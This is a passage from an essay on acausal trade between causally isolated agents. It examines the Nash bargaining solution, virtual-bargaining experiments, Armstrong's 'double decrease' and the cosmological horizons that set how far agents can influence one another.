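If 1,000 agents would reward T and 1,000 would punish it, their responses cancel out and T loses 1 unit. If 1,000 would reward it and 900 would punish it, T gains 499 units. If those numbers are reversed, T loses 501. So a large universe helps T only if T can tell which group is larger, and it greatly increases the loss from a wrong guess.

Defenders of acausal trade can correctly reply that the two groups need not be equally common, just as being able to imagine both a god who rewards faith and one who punishes it doesn't make them equally likely. But either group could be the larger one. If T thinks punishers are as likely to outnumber rewarders by 1,000 to 900 as the reverse, its average result is a loss of 1 unit, the same as if the groups were equal. T therefore needs a reason to think that rewarders are in the majority.

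Archive-haters may be less likely to adopt a policy of punishing archive-builders than archive-lovers are to adopt a policy of trading with them. Most agents have no interest in building archives, so an archive-hater usually gets what it wants without doing anything. It needs a policy of punishment only if it expects some agents to build archives for the sake of a deal. An archive-lover has a reason to think of the swap as soon as it starts thinking about unreachable agents, whereas an archive-hater first has to think of other agents' deals and then decide to obstruct them. But this extra step is a short one for an agent clever enough to imagine the deal, so the argument would not outweigh good evidence that archive-haters are far more common.

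The tiny shares in the apple example are a separate problem. They resemble Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Oesterheld argues that ECL is usually different. He imagines a box of 1,000,000 balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. The chance that the box contains no blue balls is less than one in 10^400. Similarly, agents who respond to T's choice could be extremely rare and still be almost certain to exist in a large enough universe.

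The example assumes that we know the one-in-a-thousand figure and that the balls are independent. If T has only guessed how common its partners are, the guess may be wrong for every agent at once, so adding more agents will not make T safer. The same is true of the balance between rewarders and punishers. If archive-haters are more common for some general reason, such as the way minds tend to evolve, they will probably be more common throughout the universe.

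T's evidence must therefore come from outside the imagined deal. Oesterheld thinks that evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures develop can give at least weak evidence about what distant agents value. For instance, if evolution tends to produce creatures who want knowledge preserved, T has some reason to expect more friends of archives than enemies. Weak evidence could be enough, since in the formula above a majority of a single agent brings T more than the 1 unit it gives up. But T needs to know how many agents on each side would change what they do because of agents like T, and it can't learn that from a survey of values. Some agents may love or hate archives without ever having considered rewarding or punishing anyone for building them.

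## Which deal to imagine, and what it is worth

Suppose T has good evidence that friends of archives outnumber their enemies. It still has to settle on terms, because swapping whole regions is only one of many deals that T and S would both accept. Say T promises a fraction t of any space-rich region it gets, and S promises a fraction s of any time-rich one. On average,

T gets 6 + 5s − t, and S gets 6 + 5t − s.

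Both get more than the 6 they would get alone as long as neither promises five or more times as much as the other. For example, S might give its whole region for anything over a fifth of T's, or vice versa.

The trade can still work when the agents differ over terms. If T gives half its region while S gives all of its own, T averages 10.5 and S averages 7.5. But if S helps only agents that give everything, T gets nothing in return for its half and averages 5.5, which is less than it would have averaged by ignoring S. Agents that insist on their terms have to arrive at the same ones without discussing them.

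### Agreeing without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who cannot communicate are often good at coordinating on a focal point, a solution that each expects the other to pick. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, give the example of two people who win a prize if they independently name the same make of car. If Ford comes to mind first, each has a reason to say Ford, because the other probably thought of it first too.

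Coordinating is harder when the two sides prefer different solutions, as when a couple want to spend the evening together but one would rather see a ballet and the other a football match. Isoni et al. (2019) point out that classical game theory gives no reason to pick one meeting over the other, since the game is the same from either side. T and S are in this position and have no shared memories to draw on, so anything that makes one deal stand out has to come from the deal itself.

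Virtual bargaining is the theory that people who cannot talk to each other act on the agreement they would have reached by talking. Misyak et al. (2014) propose it as an explanation of society's unwritten rules. People can skip a discussion if they can all predict how it would end. The theory closely resembles the four-step account of acausal trade, although the psychologists who developed it were thinking of people passing in corridors or playing football.

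In one of Misyak and Chater's examples, two players can coordinate on an outcome that gives them 9 and 10, or on one that gives them 12 and 1. The player who would get 1 would never agree to the second outcome, and both players know this, so both choose the first. In another example, one outcome gives them 10 and 1, and the other gives them 5 each. The unequal outcome has the higher total, but people would still agree on 5 each.

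The theory also offers a way out of a loop much like the one agents face when they simulate each other. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan argue in *The Paradox of Social Interaction* that many well-known accounts of how people understand one another are circular in this way. If we both ask what we would agree to do, we at least start from the same question.

### The boobytrap experiment

Misyak and Chater tested the theory on a prisoner's dilemma with a third option. In the ordinary game, the players get 30 points each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the other player gets 10. The third option, the boobytrap, works like cooperating, except that the player loses 1 point and anyone who defects against it gets −100.

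Standard game theory predicts that the trap will make no difference. Cooperating always scores 1 point more than setting a trap, so a selfish player never sets one, nobody is deterred, and both players defect. If the players could talk, they could do much better by agreeing that both would set traps. Each would then get 29 points, and neither could gain by cheating. They could do better still by setting traps only one time in fourteen, which is enough to make defecting no better than cooperating.

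Eighteen students at the University of Warwick first played 80 smaller games, in which each player had two of the three options, and then played the full game ten times. They had a new anonymous partner for every game. The students defected 92.5% of the time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma but only 8.9% of the time in the full game, where they cooperated 69.4% of the time and set a trap 21.7% of the time. Both players defected in 86% of the ordinary games and in none of the full ones.

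Eighteen people is a small group. They also saw the result of each game before playing the next, so they may have learned some of this behaviour. But learning can't explain all of it, because fewer than 25% defected the first time they played the smaller games with a trap, compared with 72% the first time they played the ordinary dilemma.

Players might also set traps out of spite or by mistake, and Misyak and Chater suggest ways to test for both. If a coin chose the opponent's move, a spiteful player would still set traps, but someone relying on an imagined agreement would have little reason to, because nobody can reach an agreement with a coin. To test for mistakes, experimenters could use a weaker trap that leaves a defector with 25. Players would have to set it more than two-thirds of the time to deter anyone, and random mistakes would not produce that many traps.

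The result for the ordinary dilemma matters more for T and S, though. In Misyak and Chater's theory, an imagined agreement is feasible only if neither side could gain by breaking it at the other's expense. T and S's swap fails this test, as mutual cooperation does in the ordinary game, and Misyak and Chater accept that their theory does not directly explain why people so often cooperate in one-off dilemmas. Virtual bargaining may help T choose among deals that would hold, but correlation or prediction is still needed to make a deal hold, as the boobytrap does for the students.

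People also have help that T and S lack. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) describes pairs of people with a common goal who invented codes out of minimal signals and changed a signal's meaning from one trial to the next as the task changed. People can also learn from repetition. In *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024), pairs played 30 rounds of a game in which pressing a button took points from the partner, but both players got a large bonus if exactly one pressed. One player was red and the other blue, and before each round they saw the roll of a coloured die, which they could use to decide who pressed.

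The red player could press on red and the blue player on blue, but they could equally well each press on the other's colour, or ignore the die and take turns. Le Pargneux and colleagues modelled players as watching their partner's choices to work out which of these agreements the partner was following. In the first experiment, with 118 players, this model predicted 67% of choices, while a model of players who repeat choices that have been rewarded predicted 61.5%. The agreement model was the best for only 36 players, so many were probably doing something else. T and S have no earlier rounds to watch, so they need a deal that stands out from the start.

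### Alice, Bob and fifteen units

T and S are mirror images of each other, so an equal swap is an obvious choice. Treutlein adapts a harder example from Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend on either person's aims, and both care about what happens in both places. If A and B are the amounts that Alice and Bob spend on Alice, then

Alice's utility is A + B, and Bob's is √(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)).

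Alice gets one unit of utility for every unit of resource spent on her. Bob has diminishing returns in each place, so x units of utility there require x²/2 units of resource. Without a deal, each spends everything on themselves, and Alice gets 10 units of utility while Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. A deal could gain them a lot. If Alice spent half a unit of resource on Bob, he would gain one unit of utility, because nobody has yet spent anything on him where she is.

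Let s be the total that the two of them spend on Bob. Because his returns diminish in each place, they do best to spend half of s in each, which gives him √s from each. The deals that waste nothing therefore give Alice 15 − s and Bob 2√s. Alice gets more than 10 if s is below 5, and Bob gets more than 3.16 if s is above 2.5, so both would accept any of these deals with s between 2.5 and 5.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose. Start from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome for which the two sides' gains over that point, multiplied together, are largest. For Alice and Bob, the product to maximise is

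(5 − s)(2√s − √10).

Setting its derivative to zero gives 3s − √10 × √s − 5 = 0. The solution is √s ≈ 1.92, so s is about 3.69. Alice and Bob each spend half of that, about 1.85, on Bob. Bob spends his remaining 3.15 on Alice. Alice ends up with about 11.31 and Bob with about 3.84.

| | Total spent on Bob | Alice | Bob | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5 | 10 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Best acceptable deal for Alice | 2.5 | 12.5 | 3.16 | 0 |
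| A deal that favours Alice | 3 | 12 | 3.46 | 0.60 |
| **Nash bargaining solution** | **3.69** | **11.31** | **3.84** | **0.89** |
| A deal that favours Bob | 4.5 | 10.5 | 4.24 | 0.54 |
| Best acceptable deal for Bob | 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 0 |

Adding the two utilities instead of multiplying the gains would select a deal that Bob would refuse. The sum is largest when s is 1, which gives Alice 14 and leaves Bob with 2, less than he would get alone. The sum also depends on the units. If we measured Bob's utility on a scale with twice as many points, a different deal would have the highest sum, whereas every product would double and the Nash solution would stay the same.

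Oesterheld suggested adding utilities after rescaling them so that each varies equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein shows that this can fail in the same way. In his example, two players can each get 0 by looking after themselves, and their utilities already vary equally. The outcome with the highest sum gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second player has no reason to take part.

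But once the players have chosen a deal, they can carry it out by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. In the Nash solution, a unit of utility for Bob counts about 1.92 times as much as a unit for Alice. If both players use that weight, each can work out how much to spend on Bob without considering what the other will spend. Treutlein proves that in cases like this one, players who use different weights always waste something.

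Agents who imagine different deals may not waste much. Suppose Alice and Bob each imagine the acceptable deal that is best for themselves, so Alice spends only 1.25 on Bob and Bob spends only 2.5 on Alice. Alice then gets 11.25 and Bob gets 3.82, which leaves each only slightly worse off than in the Nash solution. With smoothly diminishing returns, two agents can imagine quite different deals and still gain, as long as neither makes its delivery conditional on the other adopting its terms.

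### Why the Nash solution might stand out

Treutlein thinks that the Nash solution could be a focal point for distant agents because it follows from a few plausible requirements:

- Nobody does worse than without a deal.
- The deal leaves no possible gain unused.
- Changing the units of anyone's utility makes no difference.
- Swapping the players' names makes no difference.
- Removing options that the players would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

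Only the Nash bargaining solution satisfies all of these requirements. Agents who have never met might each find the requirements reasonable, look for a rule that satisfies them, and find the same one.

A model of haggling also supports the Nash solution. Two people take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is some chance that the talks break down for good. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the deal they reach approaches that solution.

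The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. As Treutlein defines it, Alice would get about 10.96 and Bob about 4.02, each 19% of their largest possible gain. Treutlein objects to how it treats players who share an aim. Suppose three players have one extra unit to divide, and two of them want the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that shared aim half of the unit, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds, so that each player counts equally.

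Treutlein also searched Google Scholar and found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution. He admits that this may be because Nash published first and has the more famous name. The rule is a natural choice for people who study bargaining. Misyak and Chater use it to measure how good an imagined agreement is. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements the people affected would reach, and use the same product to define the ideal. But these researchers could all read Nash, so their agreement is weak evidence about agents who could not. The argument from the requirements is more promising, though Treutlein describes it as a judgement of psychological plausibility and has no formal proof that distant agents would reason this way.

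Even if all the players used the same rule, they could still calculate different deals, because the rule works only once they know the disagreement point and who is taking part.

### What happens without a deal

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is what happens if someone walks away. T and S never actually negotiate, so neither can walk away. The obvious choice of disagreement point is the outcome where everyone pursues their own aims, which is how we found the figures of 10 and 3.16 for Alice and Bob.

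In 1953, Nash proposed a different disagreement point for bargainers who can make threats. Each chooses what to do if the talks fail, to improve the deal they will get if the talks succeed. In one of Treutlein's games, two players get 3 each if they pursue only their own interests, and the Nash solution based on that outcome gives them 4 each. But the second player could threaten an action that would leave him with 2 and the first player with −3. If that threat becomes the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the second player 4.75 and the first only 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would have got without bargaining.

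Treutlein thinks it reasonable for rational agents not to give in to this kind of coercion, and he expects threats to matter even less between agents who never communicate. That seems right if the agents only reason alike, but agents who model each other in detail may discover each other's threats, as in commitment races. Treutlein considers the choice of disagreement point a fundamental open problem.

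### Groups that do better alone

Alice and Bob can only trade with each other, but in a large universe some agents could leave the general deal and make a smaller one. A deal is coalitionally stable if no group of players could all do better by leaving it. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution sometimes fails this test.

In his example, each of three players can make 3 units for themselves. Each of the first two can instead make 2.5 units for each of the two of them, or 2 units for each of the three. The third can do very little for anyone else. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the player who contributes least gets the most. If the first two cooperated only with each other, they would get 5 each.

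In a second example, the third player benefits when the other two act separately. Without any deal, the players get 5, 5 and 15. If the first two cooperate, they get 8 each and the third falls to 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each while leaving the third with 15. Any deal that the third player prefers to no deal therefore gives the other two a reason to leave.

Treutlein concludes that "everyone looks after themselves" may be the wrong disagreement point. He suggests instead using the payoff each player could be sure of even if the others made the efficient deals among themselves that were worst for that player. In the second example, this lowers the third player's starting point from 15 to 5. But the problem remains in the first example, where the new disagreement point is still 3 for each player. The Nash solution is therefore unchanged, and the first two players still do better by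 dealing only with each other.

Treutlein proves that when players' utilities add up across places, at least one stable outcome always exists, assuming that those left out of a group might respond in the least helpful efficient way. In the first example, giving the players 5, 5 and 3 is stable. But he leaves open how agents should choose among stable outcomes. For T, this means that S might find T's deal acceptable, be able to predict T perfectly, and still decline because it has found a better group to join.

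### What an equilibrium can settle

Perhaps a theory of rational choice could rule out some of these deals. In Spohn's dependency equilibrium, the players share a belief about what everyone will do, and each player's choice has the highest expected payoff given that she makes it.

Checking this condition means comparing her choice with acts she may be certain she won't choose, and a probability conditional on something that has no chance of happening is undefined. Spohn therefore starts with beliefs that give every act some chance and lets the chances of the unchosen acts shrink towards zero.

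Suppose Alice and Bob are nearly certain that both will follow the Nash solution. They also believe that if either did anything else, the other would spend everything on themselves. Alice expects 11.31 if she spends 1.85 on Bob, and at most 10 if she does anything else. Bob expects 3.84 if he follows the solution, and at most 3.16 otherwise. Neither has a reason to change, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

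The same argument works for every other deal in the table, including the two that give one side nothing extra. Treutlein proves his general result about outcomes that improve on a Nash equilibrium using the same kind of belief, in which any departure from the deal is a sign that the others will not cooperate. He also shows that the Nash solution based on threats is a dependency equilibrium, even though it can leave a player worse off than with no deal.

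So dependency equilibria give correlated agents no reason to prefer the Nash deal to the others, and no evidence that the belief behind it is true. Alice, for example, has no clear reason to think that spending 1.8 on Bob instead of 1.85 would be a sign that he will give her nothing. Treutlein grants that assuming all players share one belief is too restrictive unless something, such as repeated play or mutual simulation, brings their beliefs together.

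The condition does rule out some cooperation. In another of Treutlein's examples, there are two kinds of player, and each player is equally likely to be either. Cooperating produces 2 units for both kinds, while defecting produces 3 units for the player's own kind and nothing for the other. Suppose everyone makes the same choice. With one other player, cooperating is worth 4 units to a player and defecting is worth 4.5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that the other player is of her kind and also produces 3 units for her by defecting. With ten others, cooperating is worth 22 and defecting 18, because the 3 units she produces for herself by defecting are a much smaller share of the total.

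### When the partner may not exist

Alice and Bob each know that the other exists. Armstrong examined how the value of a deal changes when the partners are less sure of this. In his model, two agents are mirror images of each other, and the more one has helped the other, the harder it is to help further. Once an agent has raised its partner's utility by x, it gives up its own utility at a rate of x per extra unit, so giving g units in total uses up g²/2 of its own utility.

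Suppose each thinks that the other exists with probability q, and that if it exists it will give the same amount. Each then expects to gain

qg − g²/2.

The expected gain is largest when g = q, because beyond that point each further unit loses the agent more than it can expect to get back. The gain is then q² − q²/2, or q²/2. If the partner is certain to exist (q = 1), each agent gives 1 unit, loses 0.5 by giving it, and receives 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If q is 0.1, each gives 0.1 and expects a net gain of 0.005.

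Making the partner ten times less likely has made the deal a hundred times less valuable. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". An agent is less likely to have a partner, and any partner it does have shares its doubts and so will give less. They are right to cut back, because if they each kept giving a full unit when q was 0.1, each would expect to lose 0.4.

More partners can make up for this. Suppose there are 100 possible partners, each with an independent 10% chance of existing, and that helping one does not make it harder to help another, so the costs add. The agent gives each of them 0.1, for a total cost of 0.5, and expects to receive 1 in return. Its expected gain is 100 × 0.005, or 0.5, the same as with one certain partner. About ten of the hundred will exist, and together they are worth only as much to the agent as one partner it could be sure of.

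The condition about costs matters. If every gift drew on the same resource, so that giving G units in total cost G²/2 however the agent divided them, 100 partners would be worth no more than one. The agent would give 0.1 in total and expect to gain 0.005. On the other hand, it could expect to gain more than 0.5 if it found projects that several partners valued at once.

The agents also have to estimate q well. If they believe q is 0.1 but it is really 0.05, each still gives 0.1 to every possible partner, and its expected gain is zero. If q is below 0.05, they lose on average, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of partners.

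Treutlein finds a similar double decrease in a large population with two kinds of agent. Each agent thinks that any other agent is of the opposite kind with some probability, up to one half. The utility an agent can produce is the square root of the resources it spends, and both kinds follow the Nash solution. He compares this with a version where utility is the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount. Eric Drexler had used logarithmic returns in what he called the "Paretotopia" model. Treutlein's formulas give these gains over having no deal:

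| Chance that another agent is of the opposite kind | Square root | Logarithm, 100 units of resource | Logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

When the chance falls from 50% to 10%, the gain shrinks about 67-fold with square roots, but only about 10-fold with logarithms and a billion units.

The reason is how much the agents still give each other. At 10%, an agent in the square-root version spends only about 1.2% of its resources on the opposite kind, which produces 11% of the utility that spending everything on them would. In the logarithmic version with a billion units, it spends 10% of its resources on them, which produces 89% of that maximum. This reduces the utility it produces for its own kind by only about half a percent, so it loses little by being generous to partners who probably don't exist.

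T and S are at the opposite extreme, because T always values another unit of calculations as much as the last one. If S would never deliver to a cheat, swapping whole regions is worth 5a − 1 units to T, where a is again the probability that S cooperates if T would. If both sides promise only a tenth of their regions, T's expected gain is a tenth of that, so offering less can't rescue the deal when a is one fifth or lower. T should stop trading altogether once a falls below one fifth, whereas an agent with diminishing returns always has some small gift worth making to an unlikely partner, at least in Armstrong's model and the square-root one.

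## One-way and two-way causal isolation

The LessWrong commenter who set out the four steps remarked in passing that acausal trade becomes nonsense if the isolation is two-way. On this view, the deal between T and S never made sense, because neither can influence the other. But many of the partners people have in mind are isolated in only one direction, or only temporarily.

### Arrows of influence

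Causal isolation between two agents is one-way if only one of them can affect the other, and two-way if neither can. Two people who write to each other are not isolated, because each can affect the other.

Causal isolation depends on which choice is being considered, so two agents can be isolated at one moment and in contact at another. Carlsmith's duplicates can't affect each other before both have chosen, but they might hear from each other later.

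When neither agent can influence the other, they may or may not share a past, meaning that something could have influenced both of them, and their effects may or may not be able to meet later. If T can influence S, both conditions hold, because whatever shaped T could have reached S through T, and the effects of both can meet in what S does next.

A shared past helps with prediction, because two civilisations that grew out of similar conditions may reason alike, and each can learn about the other's origins by studying its own. Civilisations with a shared future also have ordinary incentives, because T's descendants might one day meet S's and be held responsible for what T did.

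| The pair | Arrows | Shared past | Effects can meet later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people who write to each other | Both ways | Yes | Yes |
| An ancient Roman and someone alive today | One way | Yes | Yes |
| A simulated agent and a simulator who never looks at it | One way | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicates choosing at the same moment in neighbouring rooms | None | Yes | Yes |
| Two very distant quasars on opposite sides of the sky | None | No | Yes |
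| Copies of one person in separate quantum branches | None | Yes | No |
| Universes with different laws and no common origin | None | No | No |

The Romans influence us through their roads and laws, but we can't influence them. Friedman, Kaiser and Gallicchio (2013) calculated in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* that if two quasars, the brilliant centres of remote galaxies, are far enough away on opposite sides of the sky, nothing since the big bang could have influenced both before they emitted the light we now see. Their effects still meet, because light from both reaches our telescopes. The big bang here means the end of inflation, a very early burst of rapid expansion, and the two places may have shared a past before that.

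### How far away is out of reach

If space were not expanding, agents could end most isolation by waiting. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord explains that any two events in the simple spacetime of special relativity share both a past and a future. According to Ord, a signal sent today in our universe will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the expansion of space is speeding up. We can see much further, to places now 46.4 billion light years away, because their light set out when they were closer.

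For two agents who are both choosing today, Ord's figures give the following boundaries. The last is the distance at which the regions that could have influenced each agent stop overlapping, which is twice 46.4 billion light years.

| Distance apart today, in billions of light years | What is possible from now on |
|---|---|
| Under 8.2 | Either can send an offer and get an answer |
| 8.2 to 16.5 | An offer sent now arrives, but the answer never gets back |
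| 16.5 to 33.0 | No signal sent now arrives, but signals from both can meet in between |
| 33.0 to 92.8 | Their effects can never meet, though they share a past |
| Over 92.8 | Their effects can never meet, and they share no past since the big bang |

In the second row, the agent who sends the offer can influence how the other responds, but that response can't influence the sender. The isolation between those two choices is therefore one-way, even though either agent could have sent the offer.

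We can see a galaxy 30 billion light years away but can't reach it, and the same is true of more than 95% of the galaxies we can observe. Anyone who lived there early enough can influence us, much as the Romans do. But we will never see most of that galaxy's history. For a galaxy about 31 billion light years away, Ord calculates that only the first 4.1 billion years after the big bang will ever be visible from here. Anyone who appeared there later is in two-way isolation from us, although we can see their galaxy.

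We cannot reach places more than 46.4 billion light years away, and we cannot yet see them. Light from the early history of some of them is still on its way, and we will eventually be able to see regions up to 62.9 billion light years away. Travellers who left Earth at nearly the speed of light could see further in the direction they went, but they could never observe anything more than 79.4 billion light years from Earth.

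More recent calculations barely change these numbers. *Cosmological horizons* (Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin, 2025) puts the farthest distance a signal sent now can ever reach at 16.59 ± 0.18 billion light years. It gives 47.10 billion light years for how far we can see today and 63.69 billion for how far we will ever see from here, but both figures are slightly too large because the calculation leaves out radiation. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025) finds that light from the galaxies now passing out of reach has stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength, which agrees with Ord.

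Isolation also grows with time. About three galaxies move beyond our reach every year, and in roughly 150 billion years nothing outside our own small group of galaxies will be reachable. Ord notes that neighbouring groups have time for hundreds of exchanges of messages before then. Two civilisations could use that time to learn each other's values, swap source code and agree on detailed terms. After the last message, they would be as isolated as T and S, but each would know exactly who its partner was and what it had asked for.

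### Whether the isolation is permanent

All these limits assume that the expansion will keep accelerating. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, whose density is constant in the standard model of cosmology. They describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that the limits would be roughly similar for any w between −1 and −1/3. If w were above −1/3, the acceleration would stop, and light could eventually reach any galaxy. Two-way isolation between agents in our universe would then be only temporary.

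There is some evidence that dark energy is changing. In 2025, results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, were combined with other data and showed a 4.2 sigma departure from constant dark energy. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a departure that large about once in 37,000 tries. According to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), updated measurements of exploding stars have since reduced the figure to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. Chance would produce a 3.2 sigma departure about once in 700 tries. DESI's own *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) also reports 3.2 sigma. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) finds less than 3 sigma with two of the three available collections of exploding stars.

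Experts disagree about this result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as very convinced by it, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that DESI's team has misinterpreted its data.

Even if dark energy is weakening, it might not weaken enough to remove the limits. But de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz (2025), in *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI*, describe a model in which the acceleration is temporary, and find that it fits the data about as well as the standard model. T should therefore allow some chance that its descendants will one day be able to reach a partner 20 or 40 billion light years away.

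### Branches, other universes and simulations

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible outcomes has both, in separate branches of the world. For anything as large as a person, the branches in practice never come together again. Copies of the person in different branches share a history only up to the split.

This would make branches a convenient setting for a trade. Suppose T and S meet, agree on terms, and use a quantum coin flip to determine which of them takes over a region and which shuts down for good. If the interpretation is right, each then runs a region in its own branch. Each is certain that the other exists and knows exactly what the other promised, so the only remaining problem is that neither can enforce the agreement.

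Other universes are harder to classify. In some versions of inflation, space produces many separate bubbles, each of which would look like a whole universe from inside. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) concludes that, unless bubbles have collided, we cannot learn anything about the others by observation. The bubbles might still have formed from the same inflating space, and so share a distant past even if their physics looks different. A universe with entirely separate laws and no common origin would not have this shared past.

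*Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a paper about how to reason from the number of observers who might exist, suggests that observers permanently out of our reach might as well, for practical purposes, live in a disconnected universe. That is true for anyone hoping to send them something, but for T the two cases differ in an important way. Cosmologists generally expect the galaxies beyond our view to be much like those within it, so T can use astronomy and biology to estimate what agents there are like. For a universe with other laws, T would have to start by guessing the laws.

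A simulator influences the agent it simulates, so the isolation between them can be one-way at most, and if the simulator looks at the results there is none. If T runs a model of S, T and the model influence each other, but T and the real S remain as isolated as before. T could reward or punish the model, or switch it off, without affecting what S does.

### A duplicate in the next room

In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent, neither copy can influence the other's choice, whether they are in neighbouring rooms or different universes. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, points out that copies in neighbouring rooms will interact afterwards, and reserves the phrase "fully" acausal trade for cases where the agents' futures never interact.

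His term concerns only the future, so it covers two branches that share a past as well as two universes that share nothing. It also distinguishes between cases of two-way isolation within our universe. If Ord's limits hold, a trade between agents now 40 billion light years apart would be fully acausal, but one between agents 20 billion light years apart would not be, because ships from both could meet halfway.

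Kokotajlo replied to Armstrong that the underlying phenomenon is exactly the same in both cases and only the circumstances differ. He preferred the term "pre-causal acausal trade" for the next-room case, but called this a minor quibble about terminology. Another reply to *"Fully" acausal trade* argued that the next-room case mostly isn't acausal, because considerations of future interaction dominate it.

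Both replies are reasonable. The evidential case for cooperating with an exact copy is equally strong whether the copy is in the next room or another universe. But copies in neighbouring rooms may have another reason to cooperate, because they could meet afterwards. In Rose and Bill's game, defecting gains a player at most 2 units, so if a defector would later lose more than 2 units through the other player's anger, cooperating is better even under causal decision theory (CDT). If the neighbouring copies cooperated, it would be hard to tell whether they did so because they were alike or because they expected to meet.

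### Who has a causal reason to act

The student of history who leaves an apple for the descendant of a vanished civilisation can influence whether the descendant donates something in return, but the descendant comes later and can't influence the student.

Suppose the apple costs the student $2. Leaving it is worthwhile if doing so raises the chance of a $50 donation by more than 4 percentage points. This is an ordinary causal reason, so it applies even if the student follows CDT. The donor doesn't need to predict the student's choice because she can see whether the apple is there.

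The donor has no such reason. Suppose the apple is worth $70 to her, so she would gladly have paid $50 in advance to have it there. By the time she decides whether to donate, the apple is already there, and her choice can't change that. So she keeps the $50 under both CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT), like Parfit's traveller once he is home. If the student expects this, he leaves no apple, and she misses a bargain worth $20 to her.

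The student therefore has a causal reason to leave apples only if the donor has some other kind of reason to donate. The donor might be grateful, or hope that later students will hear of the donation and leave more apples. Without such motives, she could still donate under updateless decision theory (UDT), but only if the student's choice depended on a forecast of her choice.

Suppose he leaves an apple exactly when he predicts that she would pay for it, and is right with probability u. If she is someone who pays, she gains 20u on average. If she is someone who keeps the money, she gains 70(1 − u), because she gets a free apple whenever he is wrong. Paying is the better policy when

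20u > 70(1 − u)

which means that u must be above 7/9, or about 78%. That is far more accurate than the stranger in the desert had to be, and the student has only historical records to go on. Those records are mostly about the donor's ancestors, so his forecast may not depend on her at all, and then she has no reason to pay.

T and S would have the same division of roles if S could see T's region but T could not see S's. S could check whether the archives existed, and perhaps read them.

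Being able to observe T also changes which deal S is likely to keep. In the original deal, S gives up a time-rich region even if T was well placed and built no archives. That was easier to accept when S couldn't know what T had done, but now S might see that T has built nothing and still have to give up its own 2 units, as in counterfactual mugging.

S might prefer to deliver only when it can see archives. If both kept to those terms, T would average 7.5 units and S 10.5, compared with 10 each under the original deal and 6 each with no deal. T would still have a good causal reason to build archives in a space-rich region if it thought there was more than a 40% chance that S existed and would deliver on seeing them. But S would have the donor's problem, because the archives would already be there whether or not it ran any calculations in return.

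## Does trade fail when the isolation is two-way?

If S can't see T's archives and T can't see S's calculations, the isolation is two-way again. The LessWrong commenter who set out the imagined bargain thinks trade then becomes nonsense, but says so only in brackets, as one of several nitpicks, and gives no argument for it.

The claim would rule out the standard case of acausal trade. Fox describes such trade as taking place between agents "separated so that no interaction is possible", and mentions a partner in one's own future only as an asymmetrical example. If the commenter is right, only the asymmetrical example is left. The commenter is at least consistent, because the four steps are about beings that an agent cannot interact with, and one-way isolation is enough to prevent interaction, which requires influence in both directions.

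### Reconstructing the argument

Since the commenter left no reasons, the following argument is a reconstruction, and the commenter may have had something else in mind:

1. In a trade, what each side does depends on what the other does.
2. One agent's act can depend on another's only if at least one of them can influence the other.
3. Under two-way isolation, neither can.
4. So agents in two-way isolation cannot trade.

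The best support for premise 2 comes from a reader of the 2026 essay about the student and the apple. The reader pointed out that if the descendant never checks for the apple, the student could eat it and still expect the donation.

T is in the same position. If T's choice doesn't affect how likely S is to deliver, T does better by 1 unit if it cheats, whether that likelihood is 10% or 99%. Becoming more confident in S raises what T expects to receive but gives T no more reason to build archives. A participant in another online discussion made the same complaint in terms of time, arguing that in a trade, what you do now changes what you receive later, but you can't change what distant agents are producing.

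Another reader of the apple essay objected that neither side has any description of the other to base a forecast on. An older exchange on LessWrong combines the two complaints into a dilemma. If each agent can somehow verify that the other complied, calling the trade acausal is misleading. If they can't, neither has any reason to think the other is similar enough to cooperate with.

Premise 1 looks safe, since it separates trade from an exchange of gifts, but "depends on what the other does" has to include acting on a prediction of what the other will do. Even in ordinary trade, someone usually has to act on a prediction. A customer puts a coin in a vending machine because she expects a drink, and the owner filled it because he expected customers. This is a problem for premise 2, because a prediction can be accurate even if the predicted event never influences the predictor.

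Premise 3 is true by definition if we apply it only to the choices in question. Two agents may be unable to influence each other today even though something influenced both of them yesterday.

### What can replace influence

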